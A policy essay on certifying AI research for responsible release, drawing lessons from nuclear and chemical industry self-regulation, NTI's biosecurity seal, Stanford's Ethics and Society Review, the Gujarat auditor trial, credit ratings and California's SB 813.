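The most successful programme in this literature may be the one run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects American nuclear plants on the industry's behalf. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged it highly effective at reducing the risk of accidents. INPO could call on a government regulator with the power to close a plant. It twice passed its assessments to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. But the nuclear industry also had few companies and little economic competition, so the regulator's power may not fully explain the programme's success.

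### What the successful programmes had in common

King concluded from such comparisons that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. They also tend to use impartial outsiders to check compliance and give members a forum for revising the rules. This pattern fits INPO and the early years of Responsible Care, but fits the other cases less well. Responsible Care seems to have gained little from independent audits, while ISO 14001 apparently reduced pollution despite its weak penalties.

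Two programmes with similar audits produced different results, and these studies alone can't explain why. ISO 14001 certifies individual sites, whereas a chemical firm had to adopt Responsible Care to stay in its trade association. Perhaps managers who choose a standard for their own site take it more seriously. The studies also covered different industries and years and used different measures of pollution. Comparing a few programmes that differ in so many ways can suggest which features matter, but not how much each contributes.

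The third premise is therefore plausible but far from certain. On this evidence, an outside auditor doesn't guarantee better conduct, especially one who checks procedures instead of results. King and Lenox argued that penalties need to come from "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who know enough to judge each member. They could study chemical firms only because the law required those firms to publish their emissions, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI research has no comparable public record of the harm each laboratory's papers cause.

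### When a certificate makes people less careful

Even if a certificate doesn't change researchers, it may affect the people who rely on it. The Partnership on AI warned that new review procedures for AI research could create a false sense of security. If researchers and reviewers believe they have dealt with every risk but have missed a serious one, the result could be more dangerous than having no review. The Partnership was especially worried about reviews that happen only once. A seal could add to the false sense of security because people can see it without reading the review.

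A certificate that replaces other checks does harm whenever the expert advice catches fewer hazards than those checks did. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers, 20 of which contain a serious hazard, and its reviewers catch half of these, so 10 get through. Then every team starts seeking and following expert advice before submitting, and the reviewers stop looking for hazards in certified papers. If the advisers catch 14 of the 20, only 6 get through. If they catch 8, then 12 get through, which is more than before. Only 6 would have got through if the reviewers had still caught half of the hazardous papers that reached them.

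A shared seal can also hide differences between the firms that hold it, which King and Lenox called a smoke screen. Without a common programme, each chemical firm would have responded to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could have learned something from the response. As members of Responsible Care, careful and careless firms could look much the same. Similarly, a funder that asks each laboratory how it handles dangerous results will get some thoughtful answers and some evasive ones, a difference it won't see if it accepts a certificate instead.

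In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed ways to stop people from reading too much into audits of leading AI companies, including four assurance levels. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest, they can rule out significant deception. They believe current practice reaches at most the first level and the top two are not yet feasible. A research certificate could similarly show whether the certifier had searched a team's files or only read its statement.

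Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state its assumptions and to expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold, since a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. The staff a certificate relies on can also change quickly. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that Meta has disbanded its responsible AI team and Microsoft has eliminated its Ethics & Society division. A certificate should lapse if the laboratory dismisses the staff who made sure risky projects went to an adviser.

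Such details help only people who read them, and many will see only the seal. Before launching, a certifier could test whether the seal misleads readers by showing some of them a paper with the seal and others the same paper without it, then asking both groups whether the released model is safe to use. If those who saw the seal were more confident that the model is safe, they would be inferring something the certifier had never checked.

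### From chemical plants to researchers

These programmes all certified firms or industrial sites, so they are a better guide to certifying laboratories than to certifying a single release. Responsible Care especially resembles a laboratory certificate based on good procedures. Its members set their own targets, and nobody told a plant to stop emitting a specific chemical. A certificate for following specific advice would leave a team less room to comply in name only.

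Individual researchers also differ from firms in how they could evade a standard. An executive at a chemical company may sign a commitment that plant managers barely know about. A researcher who works alone and promises to withhold a model also decides whether to upload it. That makes an empty promise harder to excuse, though members of a large research team may also know little about what their leader promised.

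A researcher, however, has less reason than a company to protect the field's reputation. King and Lenox observed that a company as large as DuPont is hurt so much by its industry's bad reputation that it may gain from improving standards even if others do nothing. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, noted that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which tempts each firm to leave the effort to others. A doctoral student has even less at stake in the reputation of AI research. A leading AI company is more like DuPont and might join to protect the field's reputation as well as its own.

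The effect of certification on researchers would also be harder to measure. A chemical plant's emissions can be measured every year, yet 15 years of data from 821 plants showed no clear effect of outside audits. Most AI researchers will never cause a serious incident, with or without a certificate, so incidents would be too rare to show a difference. A certifier would have to count how often teams changed a release because of expert advice.

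## How certificates could be awarded

The fourth premise is that a certifier can base its awards on sound advice at an affordable cost. No organisation appears to have tried this with AI research, but two projects have come close. In 2018 biosecurity specialists designed a seal for careful biologists, and since 2020 a panel at Stanford University has advised AI researchers about the risks of their projects.

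### The biosecurity seal of approval

Nath and Yassif, in their proposal for NTI, designed the seal for virology and for synthetic biology, whose researchers write and edit genetic material. They gave examples of what researchers, laboratories or whole organisations could do to earn it:

- Assess the risks of each new project themselves before starting it. iGEM, a student competition in synthetic biology, was developing a tool for this.
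- Sign a public pledge to consider misuse when designing and publishing research.
- Train laboratory staff in biosecurity regularly.
- Buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from companies that follow the International Gene Synthesis Consortium's practices for screening orders and customers.

Receipts would show where a laboratory bought its DNA, and attendance lists would show who took the training. But a team can sign a pledge in a minute and fill in a self-assessment without thinking hard. None of these practices requires outside advice.

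Nath and Yassif wanted gatekeepers to award the seal. Their candidates included collections that supply pathogen samples, DNA synthesis companies, journals, research consortia and national academies of science. A gatekeeper could refuse to serve anyone without the seal, which would be simple to run but might seem "draconian". It could instead serve holders faster, which researchers would accept more readily but would be difficult to put into practice. Either way, a company that sells DNA would be judging its own customers, and under the stricter rule it would lose a sale each time it refused one. These incentives also suit biology better than AI, because a virologist has to get samples from someone, while many AI researchers can work with public data and rented computers.

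The proposal left open who should write the criteria, how anyone would verify compliance, what the reward should be, and whether the seal should go to individuals, laboratories or institutions. Nath and Yassif suggested that one gatekeeper could write the criteria for a pilot and revise them later with the wider field, and that in universities the seal could cover a principal investigator's whole laboratory. On verification, they said only that it would need staff time and support that did not yet exist.

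By the spring of 2019, the list of criteria had grown. NTI's *Biosecurity Seal of Approval*, a chart for a working group to discuss, proposed standards for institutions that handle dangerous pathogens or run certain risky experiments, such as making a pathogen more transmissible. Each institution would need a committee to review such research, a plan to reduce the risks, and an up-to-date inventory of its pathogens. Staff with access to the most dangerous materials would undergo yearly drug tests, background checks and psychological checks. A review body would also examine risky papers before publication. A large institute with its own biosafety office could meet these standards far more easily than a small laboratory.

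The "no undercut" principle on the chart would be useful in AI. Under this principle, if one organisation rejects research because of its risks, no other organisation publishes it without specific consultation. Applied to certificates, the principle would stop a refused team from quietly trying another certifier.

*Proposed Global Norms for Microbiology, Synthetic Biology, and Emerging Biotechnologies* (Carter, Morse and Yassif, 2019) presents iGEM, a student competition, as a model. iGEM reviews projects at the planning stage and again before teams publicise their results. It prohibits a few kinds of experiment and keeps a "white list" that shows which projects need no extra scrutiny. A safety committee looks closely at the riskier projects that remain, so experts can spend their time on the cases that need it.

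In April 2019, participants at a meeting that NTI held in London proposed at least two pilots of the seal, involving organisations in rich, middle-income and poor countries. It is unclear whether any pilot ran, because the NTI account of the working group reports no results. NTI's *Visibility Initiative for Responsible Science (VIRS)* describes a later project with Stanford that grew out of the same initiative. Its researchers interviewed organisations about how they manage biological risks, and a casebook of real practices followed in 2023. NTI said it started the project because life science had no established best practices for preventing accidents and misuse. This lack may also explain why the seal stalled, if it did stall, since a certifier needs agreed practices to certify.

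### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) shows what happens when experts routinely question AI researchers about harm, though it awards no certificate. Ordinary ethics boards in the United States protect the people who take part in a study, and under federal rules they should not consider the long-range effects of applying its results. ESR does consider those effects, and the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) does not release grant money until a project has been through the review.

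*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. Applicants attach a statement, usually about a page long, on the main risks their research poses to society and what they will do about them. HAI reviews the proposals on merit and sends those it wants to fund to a panel of professors from fields such as computer science, philosophy, medicine and history. At least two panelists read each proposal, one who knows the field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and privately score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying proposals, and either recommends funding or asks the researchers to respond. HAI makes the final decision.

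In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 projects, six with large grants and 35 with small ones. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the small ones. It eventually supported all 41, although at least one member had wanted to veto several.

Some of the researchers' commitments would have been easy to certify. One team was developing a sensor to measure stress at work, which an oppressive employer could misuse. It promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper from the project, which anyone can check by reading the papers. Another team acknowledged that authoritarian states might use its remote-sensing models for surveillance, and promised to concentrate on sustainability. The panelists objected that naming a danger does not prevent it, but they passed the project without asking for a reply. A panel that sees itself as a coach can reasonably do that, but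 a promise like this would have given a certifier very little to certify.

The panel was also better at finding risks than at suggesting remedies. It raised new issues on 26 of the 35 small projects, but offered specific ways to reduce a risk only six times. Some researchers complained that they could not tell from the comments how serious a problem was or whether they had dealt with it. Advisers for a certificate would have to be more specific.

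Researchers mostly liked the process. All survey respondents were willing to go through it again, and 58 percent said it had influenced their project's design. Answers came from only 23 projects, so the true share could easily be 40 or 75 percent. In interviews, four of 16 researchers could name a concrete change, and one had reorganised the whole project around privacy. Nobody had measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few had chosen the grant programme because of the review.

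Money probably explains much of their cooperation. Among respondents whose projects passed without a reply, 37 percent would return only if the review were compulsory. According to Stanford HAI (2024), ESR had by then reviewed over 160 proposals worth more than $67 million, or roughly $420,000 each. A certificate would have to attract researchers without comparable funding. There is some demand for reviews without funding. According to The Stanford Daily, ESR has received requests for them outside the grant process.

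For some projects, sound advice may not exist yet. One team that ESR reviewed wanted to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. The team realised that someone could use its algorithm to find poisons, and promised to publicise the proper uses and monitor what users did. The panel encouraged it to do more, because the tool would appeal strongly to malicious users. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They went back to ESR, which started to develop its own framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine. A certifier in that position could only refuse, wait, or certify that the team had followed advice that the advisers thought incomplete.

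The review is still in use. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* call, which closed in August 2026, offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000 and requires every applicant to submit an ESR statement.

### Grading how much the certifier checked

Bernstein and colleagues interviewed a medical researcher who asked whether ESR certification would mean that a project was ethically sound. The researcher doubted that the panel should have much say over funding unless it also took the blame when an approved project went wrong. A certificate that shows only a pass raises the same question, because readers can't tell how thoroughly the panel reviewed the project.

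An alternative is to use the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for audits of leading AI companies. These grade how much confidence an audit deserves, not how well the company behaved. Level 1, the recommended baseline, supports conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2, the near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's claims, and assess risks across the whole organisation. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet achievable.

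In a research scheme, level 1 could mean that the certifier compared the advice with the team's public files. At level 2, the certifier might also search the team's private storage and interview each author separately. The certificate would state both the level and what the advisers asked for, because neither can be inferred from the other. A team that withheld an important model might have only a level 1 check, while a team that published everything with its advisers' agreement might have a level 2 check.

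Different levels of checking let a certifier examine dangerous projects closely without examining harmless ones more than necessary. But teams would choose the least intrusive level if they could, so the advisers should set the level according to the hazard. Some readers would also mistake level 1 for a bad mark, when it only means that the certifier checked less.

### One application from start to finish

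Suppose four researchers have built a model that copies a person's voice from a five-second recording. They hope to publish their paper, code and trained model in April. The invented procedure below shows what a certifier would have to decide.

On 2 March the team files its paper, code and model, with a list of everything it plans to release. The certifier computes a hash of each file and returns a dated receipt, so the team can show it had the work by then if a rival publishes first. The receipt costs almost nothing, but colleagues may still cite whoever published first. A public notice would give the team a stronger claim, but fraudsters would learn from it that five seconds of speech is now enough. Even a private receipt could reassure researchers, since Hill and Stein found that scientists greatly overestimate the risk of being beaten to publication while they wait. The certifier should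 accept only complete manuscripts, or teams will file half-formed ideas to claim them.

The certifier then picks two advisers, so the team can't choose lenient ones. Following Stanford's practice, it pairs a speech researcher with someone from another field, here a specialist in telephone fraud. But the speech researcher who understands the model best may well be building a competing one. The certifier could let the team exclude two people by name, though the team might use this to avoid its harshest critics. The certifier also has to decide whether the advisers stay anonymous. At Stanford, panelists write their first comments anonymously to avoid damaging relations with colleagues. Anonymous advisers can be franker, but the team can't tell whether one of them has a conflict of interest.

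On 23 March the team receives written advice. To earn the certificate, the team must hold back the trained model until 1 September, warn telephone companies before releasing it, and remove from the paper the settings that make a cloned voice convincing over a poor line. The advisers also suggest, but do not require, building a tool to detect cloned speech. Separating requirements from suggestions makes clear what the certificate depends on, but it also means the advisers must set firm requirements even when they are unsure. The September date, for example, is a guess about how long the telephone companies need, and nobody can show that July would be too soon.

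The team accepts the delay and the warning but objects that another group has already published the same settings. The advisers read the earlier paper and drop the requirement. Stanford's panel also dropped a question after hearing from a team studying sea levels. The panel had asked how the team would share its findings with nearby indigenous communities, and the team explained that living near the ice sheets did not make a community's sea level change more than anyone else's. To limit the delay, a certifier could allow at most two rounds of replies. Only three of Stanford's 35 small projects needed more than one round, but a fixed limit will leave some disputes unresolved, and the certificate will have to record them.

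On 13 April the team submits the exact files it intends to publish. The certifier's staff confirm that the files leave out the model and that the code does not download it from elsewhere. This takes an afternoon and needs no expert. The certifier records new hashes so that it can later check whether the published files are the same. If any change voided the certificate, the team could not correct a typo without losing it. The certifier could allow edits to the text but not the code, though a determined team could then add a dangerous detail to the text.

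Two days later the paper appears with this certificate:

> Two independent advisers examined the paper, code and trained model in March. They required the authors to withhold the model until 1 September and to warn telephone companies before releasing it. The certifier checked the published files on 13 April and did not find the model. It will check again in September. This certificate does not mean that the method is safe.

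The wording is too long for a badge, so the paper would carry a small seal that links to it.

The certificate is provisional until September, when it lapses unless the team reports what it did. Once the team has met its last condition, the certificate describes past events and does not need to expire, because nobody can take back a published paper. A more powerful version of the model would be a new release and need a new certificate. The team does not have to renew its certificate, but old certificates will remain in circulation even when the advice behind them looks naive.

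If the advisers had insisted on removing the settings and the certifier had refused the certificate, the team could have appealed. Three experts new to the case would read the same file. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors in an audit without letting them influence its conclusions, and an appeal could have the same limits. Each appeal requires three more experts. A fee would discourage hopeless appeals, but it would also discourage good ones from teams that can't afford it.

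Suppose that in June one of the four authors uploads the model to a public website. The certifier gives the team two weeks to explain itself and then withdraws the certificate. The withdrawal gets its force from a public notice, but people could also learn from the notice that the model is available, so the certifier could first ask the website to remove the file. The other three authors lose their certificate for something they did not do. If they could keep it, though, a team could arrange for a departing student to take the blame. The notice could at least record which authors reported the breach.

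In this example, the team publishes about six weeks after filing, and spends most of that time waiting.

### Why authors hide risks

The voice-cloning team told its advisers everything, although it had a reason to withhold information. The advisers asked more of the team once they learned that the cloned voice was convincing over a poor telephone line.

Stanford's applicants showed a mild form of the problem. According to Bernstein and colleagues, early statements commonly named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. ESR responded by requiring applicants to explain what they would do about each risk, so arguing that a risk was small was no longer enough.

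Funders can unintentionally discourage applicants from being candid about harms. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that applicants have little incentive to mention negative impacts when the criteria cover only benefits to the public. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* explains that applicants to Horizon 2020, a European Union research programme, filled in a checklist of ethics issues and had to write an extra annex only if they declared one. They could therefore save work by declaring none. As a safeguard, the programme's staff or outside experts looked at every proposal in line for funding.

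A certifier should promise that no team will lose a certificate because of a hazard it disclosed, and judge the team only on what it does next. The certifier should also keep its file on the team from funders, employers and conference reviewers, who might hold the disclosure against the team. Stanford's arrangement offers less protection, since HAI's 2026 call lists the review's recommendations among the criteria for choosing grant winners. Applicants could reasonably worry that they would lose the grant if they wrote a frank statement, even though the panel supported every project in its first year.

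The promise can't cover a team that admits it has already given the model to friends. That is a breach, and protecting the team would let teams break the rules and avoid the consequences by confessing. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for safety researchers and auditors who act in good faith, on condition that auditors follow established best practices. A certifier could similarly limit protection to teams that have broken no commitment and that disclose a hazard before anyone else finds it.

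Even then, teams have some incentive to hide things, because honest disclosure may lead to stricter advice. Suppose that revealing the telephone result adds 6 weeks of delay, and that a team caught hiding it is refused a certificate for which it would have accepted 12 weeks of delay. The team gains, on average, by hiding the result if the advisers would discover it less than half the time. In about three-quarters of the small projects, Stanford's panel found issues that applicants had not mentioned. But an overlooked consequence is much easier to spot than a test result the team has hidden.

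A well-written risk statement is also weaker evidence of thought now that a chatbot can produce one in a minute. One engineer told the Stanford interviewers that the team set aside two hours to think of bad uses for its technology because it expected the review. A team could now skip that discussion and have a chatbot write the statement. Advisers could instead question the authors in a video call. Bernstein and colleagues considered replacing written replies with conversations to make the review feel less adversarial, but expected the conversations to take more of the panel's time.

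### Keeping dangerous details secret

Advisers need to see details that should not be made public. Carter and colleagues wanted institutions to publish how they review biosecurity risks and what they decide, while weighing the danger of the information itself. For AI audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. They would also let a few auditors read certain sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

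A certifier could split its files in a similar way. Advisers would receive most of the voice-cloning paper by email but read the most dangerous settings on a computer in the certifier's office. Fewer experts would agree to advise if they had to travel, especially from abroad, so the certifier would have to reserve office visits for the riskiest papers.

Secrecy also makes it harder for others to learn from the reviews. The Stanford Ethics and Society Review offers applicants a collection of past statements as examples, but only people at the university can see it because the researchers who wrote the statements did not want them made public. A certifier could write fictional examples instead, but these would not show critics whether its real advice was good.

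The "no undercut" principle is hard to combine with secrecy, because certifiers can consult each other only if they know who has refused what. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute proposed a record of papers rejected for their risks, with details such as the subfield and the authors' institution, partly to detect discrimination. If this record were public, it would help malicious readers find dangerous research. Certifiers could exchange hashes of refused papers, but a team could avoid a match by making a tiny edit, since any edit changes the hash. Exchanging titles and authors' names in confidence would work better, but would create another list that someone might want to steal.

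### Finding enough reviewers

AI tools have made papers much easier to produce, and reviewers were already scarce. In *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, the statistics blogger Jessica relays reports that ACL, a conference on language technology, received more than 17,000 submissions in its latest cycle, up from about 10,000 in the previous one. The machine-learning journal TMLR now receives 500 submissions in 19 days, which used to take about 60. These figures are second-hand, but they suggest that a certifier could receive a very large number of applications.

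At 500 papers every 19 days, TMLR would receive about 9,600 a year. Suppose all of them applied for a certificate, staff spent ten minutes sorting each one, and two advisers each spent ten hours on every paper with a risk of misuse. The workload would then depend almost entirely on what counts as a risk. Holtcamp reported a biomedical survey in which reviewers saw dual-use potential in 2.9 percent of projects. Stanford HAI reports that the possibility of deliberate misuse arose in 61 percent of its projects.

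| | 2.9 percent go to advisers | 61 percent go to advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Papers for advisers | 280 | 5,900 |
| Hours of sorting | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Hours of expert advice | 5,600 | 117,000 |
| Full-time workers, at 1,700 hours a year | 4 | 70 |

A certifier could probably find the equivalent of four full-time people for one journal, but probably not seventy. It would therefore need something like iGEM's white list to exempt papers such as a proof about how fast an algorithm runs. Bernstein and colleagues estimated that trained staff or graduate students could sort out about half of Stanford's proposals before professors saw them. Sorting out only half here would still leave advisers with 4,800 papers to read. The more papers are sorted out, the more hazards will be missed. For example, a white list would have exempted Galston's thesis on flowering plants.

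Software can do some of the work. Jessica distinguishes basic checks, such as whether a paper cites sources that don't exist, from attempts to detect good science automatically. She warns that authors will adapt to whatever the software rewards. For a certificate, a program could safely check whether a repository contains a model that the team promised to withhold. But if a program rated how dangerous each paper was, authors would soon learn which words to avoid. Sending an unpublished hazard to another company's AI system would also give more people access to it.

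TMLR has announced a limit on how many papers each author can submit, and a certifier could similarly limit each laboratory's applications. But a laboratory with only two applications a year might use them on whichever projects would pass most easily. The certifier could exempt hazardous projects from the limit, which would also give teams a reason to be frank about danger.

The cost per project looks manageable. At an assumed $100 an hour, twenty hours of advice would cost $2,000, less than 3 percent of a $75,000 Stanford grant, though a doctoral student with no grant could not easily pay it. Finding people with the right knowledge may be harder than finding the money. The voice-cloning team needed someone who understood telephone fraud and could follow a machine-learning paper, and such a person probably has a demanding job at a bank or a telephone company. A certifier could pay these experts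 a retainer, or ask their employers to lend them for a few days a year in return for early warning of new kinds of fraud. Those employers would then learn about unpublished methods before their competitors, so the certifier would have to send each warning to the whole industry at once.

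## Auditing the research and the certifier

The fifth premise is that someone finds the breaches and that the certifier stays honest. A team that has promised to withhold a model may share it anyway, and a certifier that depends on fees may choose not to look for breaches. Nobody has much experience of auditing research for this purpose, but there is good evidence, including a randomised trial, about private auditors who work for the businesses they inspect.

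### What an auditor of research could verify

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the voice-cloning team kept its promises. Several kinds of record would help, though each has a weakness.

| Question | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| When did the team file its work? | The certifier's dated receipt and the hash of each file | The team may have filed only part of the work |
| What did it release, and when? | Dated versions of the paper and code in public repositories | A team can rewrite a repository's history or post under another name |
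| Who received the restricted model? | Download logs and signed user agreements | The log stops at the first recipient, who may pass the file on |
| Are the agreed safeguards present? | The auditor's own tests, such as trying to clone a voice without its owner's consent | A skilled user with a copy of the model may be able to remove the safeguard |

None of these records covers results that the team never disclosed. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of leading AI companies to see how each company allocates its computing power, read its governance records and interview its staff. Computing records could expose a large training run that a team left out of its file, but probably not a small experiment on a researcher's own laptop. Informal sharing is just as hard to detect, because a researcher can hand a colleague a memory stick or explain the crucial settings over dinner.

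If the withheld model turns up on a public website, the auditor knows that a copy leaked but not who leaked it. The team could put a different hidden mark in each copy it gives out, so that a leaked file can be traced to its first recipient. But a recipient who knows about the mark may be able to remove it, and even an intact mark can't show whether the recipient leaked the file or had it stolen.

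Interviews can fill some of the gaps. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) has separate questions for each group involved with an AI system, from its leaders and developers to the people it affects. It also has a rubric of good practice for each stage of the work and a template for the final report. The researchers tried these on a private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's housing tool, and six expert interviews gave the approach further early support.

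Kim and colleagues call their method "assurance" because it examines how people built a system as well as what the system does, and aims to help them improve it. The same separate interviews could also serve a different purpose, catching a dishonest team. An auditor could ask each of the four voice-cloning researchers what they had built that was not in the paper, and who else had a copy. To hide something, all four would have to keep up the same false story, which is harder than one person writing it down.

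### Random checks, triggered checks and reports from staff

No certifier could examine every release this closely. If it selects releases at random, no team can be sure of avoiding a check, and being picked implies nothing bad about anyone. With equal odds, a certifier would waste most of its checks on teams whose advisers had asked for no change, so it should select more heavily from those that promised to withhold something.

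Events can also trigger checks. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining periodic deep assessments with reviews after major changes, such as a new release or a serious incident, and with automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. For research, the triggers might include a fraud that uses the published method, the departure of an author, or a follow-up paper that relies on the withheld model. Software could search public repositories every night for a copy of that model. These checks focus on places where trouble is likely, but most happen after the harm has begun.

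Undisclosed results and informal sharing will usually come to light only if a colleague reports them. Such reports can also help make up for infrequent random checks. Suppose a certifier checks 20 percent of releases at random, and each check has a 50 percent chance of finding a breach. It catches 10 percent of fakers, far below the 28 percent needed to deter the careless laboratory in the earlier example. Now suppose colleagues' reports and public incidents expose 20 percent of breaches, independently of the random checks. A faker escapes with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the certifier catches 28 percent and is almost exactly at the threshold. Without the reports and incidents, it would have to check 56 percent of releases to catch as many.

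People will make these reports only if they expect protection. The certifier can keep their names secret and refuse certificates to laboratories that retaliate. It also has to protect teams from malicious reports, since a rival could use an accusation to delay their paper. A report should therefore prompt a check, but never be enough by itself to withdraw a certificate.

### Auditors in Gujarat

Checks on researchers achieve little if the certifier ignores the results. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether different incentives could make private auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat more honest.

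Since 1996 a court order had required many factories there to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. The scheme had sensible safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years. No audit firm could inspect the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for filing a false report.

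But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Among plants that reported a payment, the average was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors can't have been taking all the samples for 24,000 rupees.

The study covered 473 plants. For a randomly chosen 233 of them, the researchers and the regulator changed the system in four ways:

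- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning and typically within ten days. These colleges never competed for the same plants.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

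The table shows the share of airborne particle readings between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit. An auditor who wanted to invent a legal reading without attracting attention would naturally choose a number in that range.

| | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the particle limit, while back-checks found that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as legal, and the reform cut such false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from better auditors.

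Plants in the reformed system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Responsible Care's outside audits, which covered management systems rather than emissions, had no such clear effect.

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could take the higher pay without doing better work if nobody checked it. Back-checks would have less effect if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. And an auditor assigned at random would still skip the sampling if the fee didn't cover it.

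A study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires found that higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely. False reporting in Gujarat did not end, as the gap between 39 and 14 percent shows. The experiment lasted only two years, so nobody knows whether plants and auditors would have found ways around the new rules.

A research certifier could adopt most of this. It could assign advisers at random, pay them the same whatever they conclude, and have experts from outside the scheme repeat one in five reviews. A very low price for a certificate would be a warning sign, as it was in Gujarat. For example, a $200 fee could not cover the twenty hours of expert reading assumed earlier.

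However, back-checks work less well on judgements than on pollution. The engineering colleges could measure the same chimney again, but two careful experts can read the same manuscript and honestly disagree, as the NSABB's members did over bird flu. Repeat reviews would still reveal an adviser who almost always demands less than others do, though it would take many cases to be sure.

A funder could get a clearer answer by sending the certifier an invented manuscript with a known hazard and seeing whether the advisers notice. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Rahman (2012) for this kind of test, in which someone secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. The test would take up scarce experts' time, and somebody would have to write a convincing description of dangerous research without making it useful to criminals.

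### Credit ratings before 2008

A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks bundled loans and paid agencies to rate the bundles. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl describes how a bank could go to a more compliant competitor if an agency's analyst thought a bundle did not deserve the top grade. The agencies had government approval, but in Scholl's view it would have made no sense for them to behave better. Refusing business would have lost them customers immediately, while the penalties came years later and were never large enough to threaten their survival.

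Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that support the view that money influenced credit ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that within a single agency, the internal surveillance team judged bundles of debt more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, so the agency had the expertise to do better. The gap between the two teams' judgments also predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

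Reformers have mostly kept the basic arrangement. In 2008 the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general that clients would pay for ratings in advance. This makes it harder for a client to withhold the fee after a bad rating, but the client can still go to another agency next time. In accounting, a 2002 US law created a non-profit body that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the US financial regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

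A research certifier could likewise charge its fee on application and keep it whatever the outcome. But a laboratory that expects to publish 20 papers a year would be a valuable customer. If several certifiers were competing for its business, each would know that it could lose the laboratory to a rival by refusing to certify a paper, just as rating agencies lost business when they disappointed a bank.

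### The dispute over licensed private certifiers

In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed that governments license private bodies to regulate AI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance non-profit Fathom, has since argued for a similar scheme. Governments would decide what level of safety they want, and licensed "independent verification organizations" would work out how to test for it. Developers that chose to take part would need a certificate from one of these organizations and would gain some protection from lawsuits.

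The case for this design is that it separates the political question of how much risk society should accept from the technical question of how risky a system is. Freedman wrote that keeping them apart could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Verifiers would also compete, which should encourage them to find better ways to measure safety. A government could withdraw the licence of any verifier that failed to deliver the required results. In Hadfield and Clark's version, the private regulator could itself impose meaningful penalties on developers.

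California came close to enacting such a scheme. Fathom sponsored SB 813, a state bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the bill's successive digests, which show how much it changed. In the first version, the state's attorney general would have approved private certifiers for three years at a time. Each certifier would have submitted a plan for reducing dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. If a certified model then injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

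That protection could have been very valuable to developers, which would have made certificates attractive and lenient certifiers even more so. Scholl expects competing verifiers to meet the government's minimum rules and then focus on being fast and cheap, because anything else would be bad for business. He doubts that customers would object. Building buyers want strict fire rules because they could be inside during a fire, but AI buyers may take light checking as a sign that the developer focused on useful features. Much of the harm could fall on people who are neither developers nor customers. He also doubts that facts can be insulated from politics, since evidence that vaccines are safe has not kept vaccines out of political disputes.

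Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. Scholl replies that this would also remove the competition that was supposed to produce better tests. In the Gujarat trial, auditors could not compete for clients, but the most accurate ones earned 50 percent more per audit than the least accurate. Paying accurate verifiers more, or assigning them a larger share of the work, might similarly preserve some competition.

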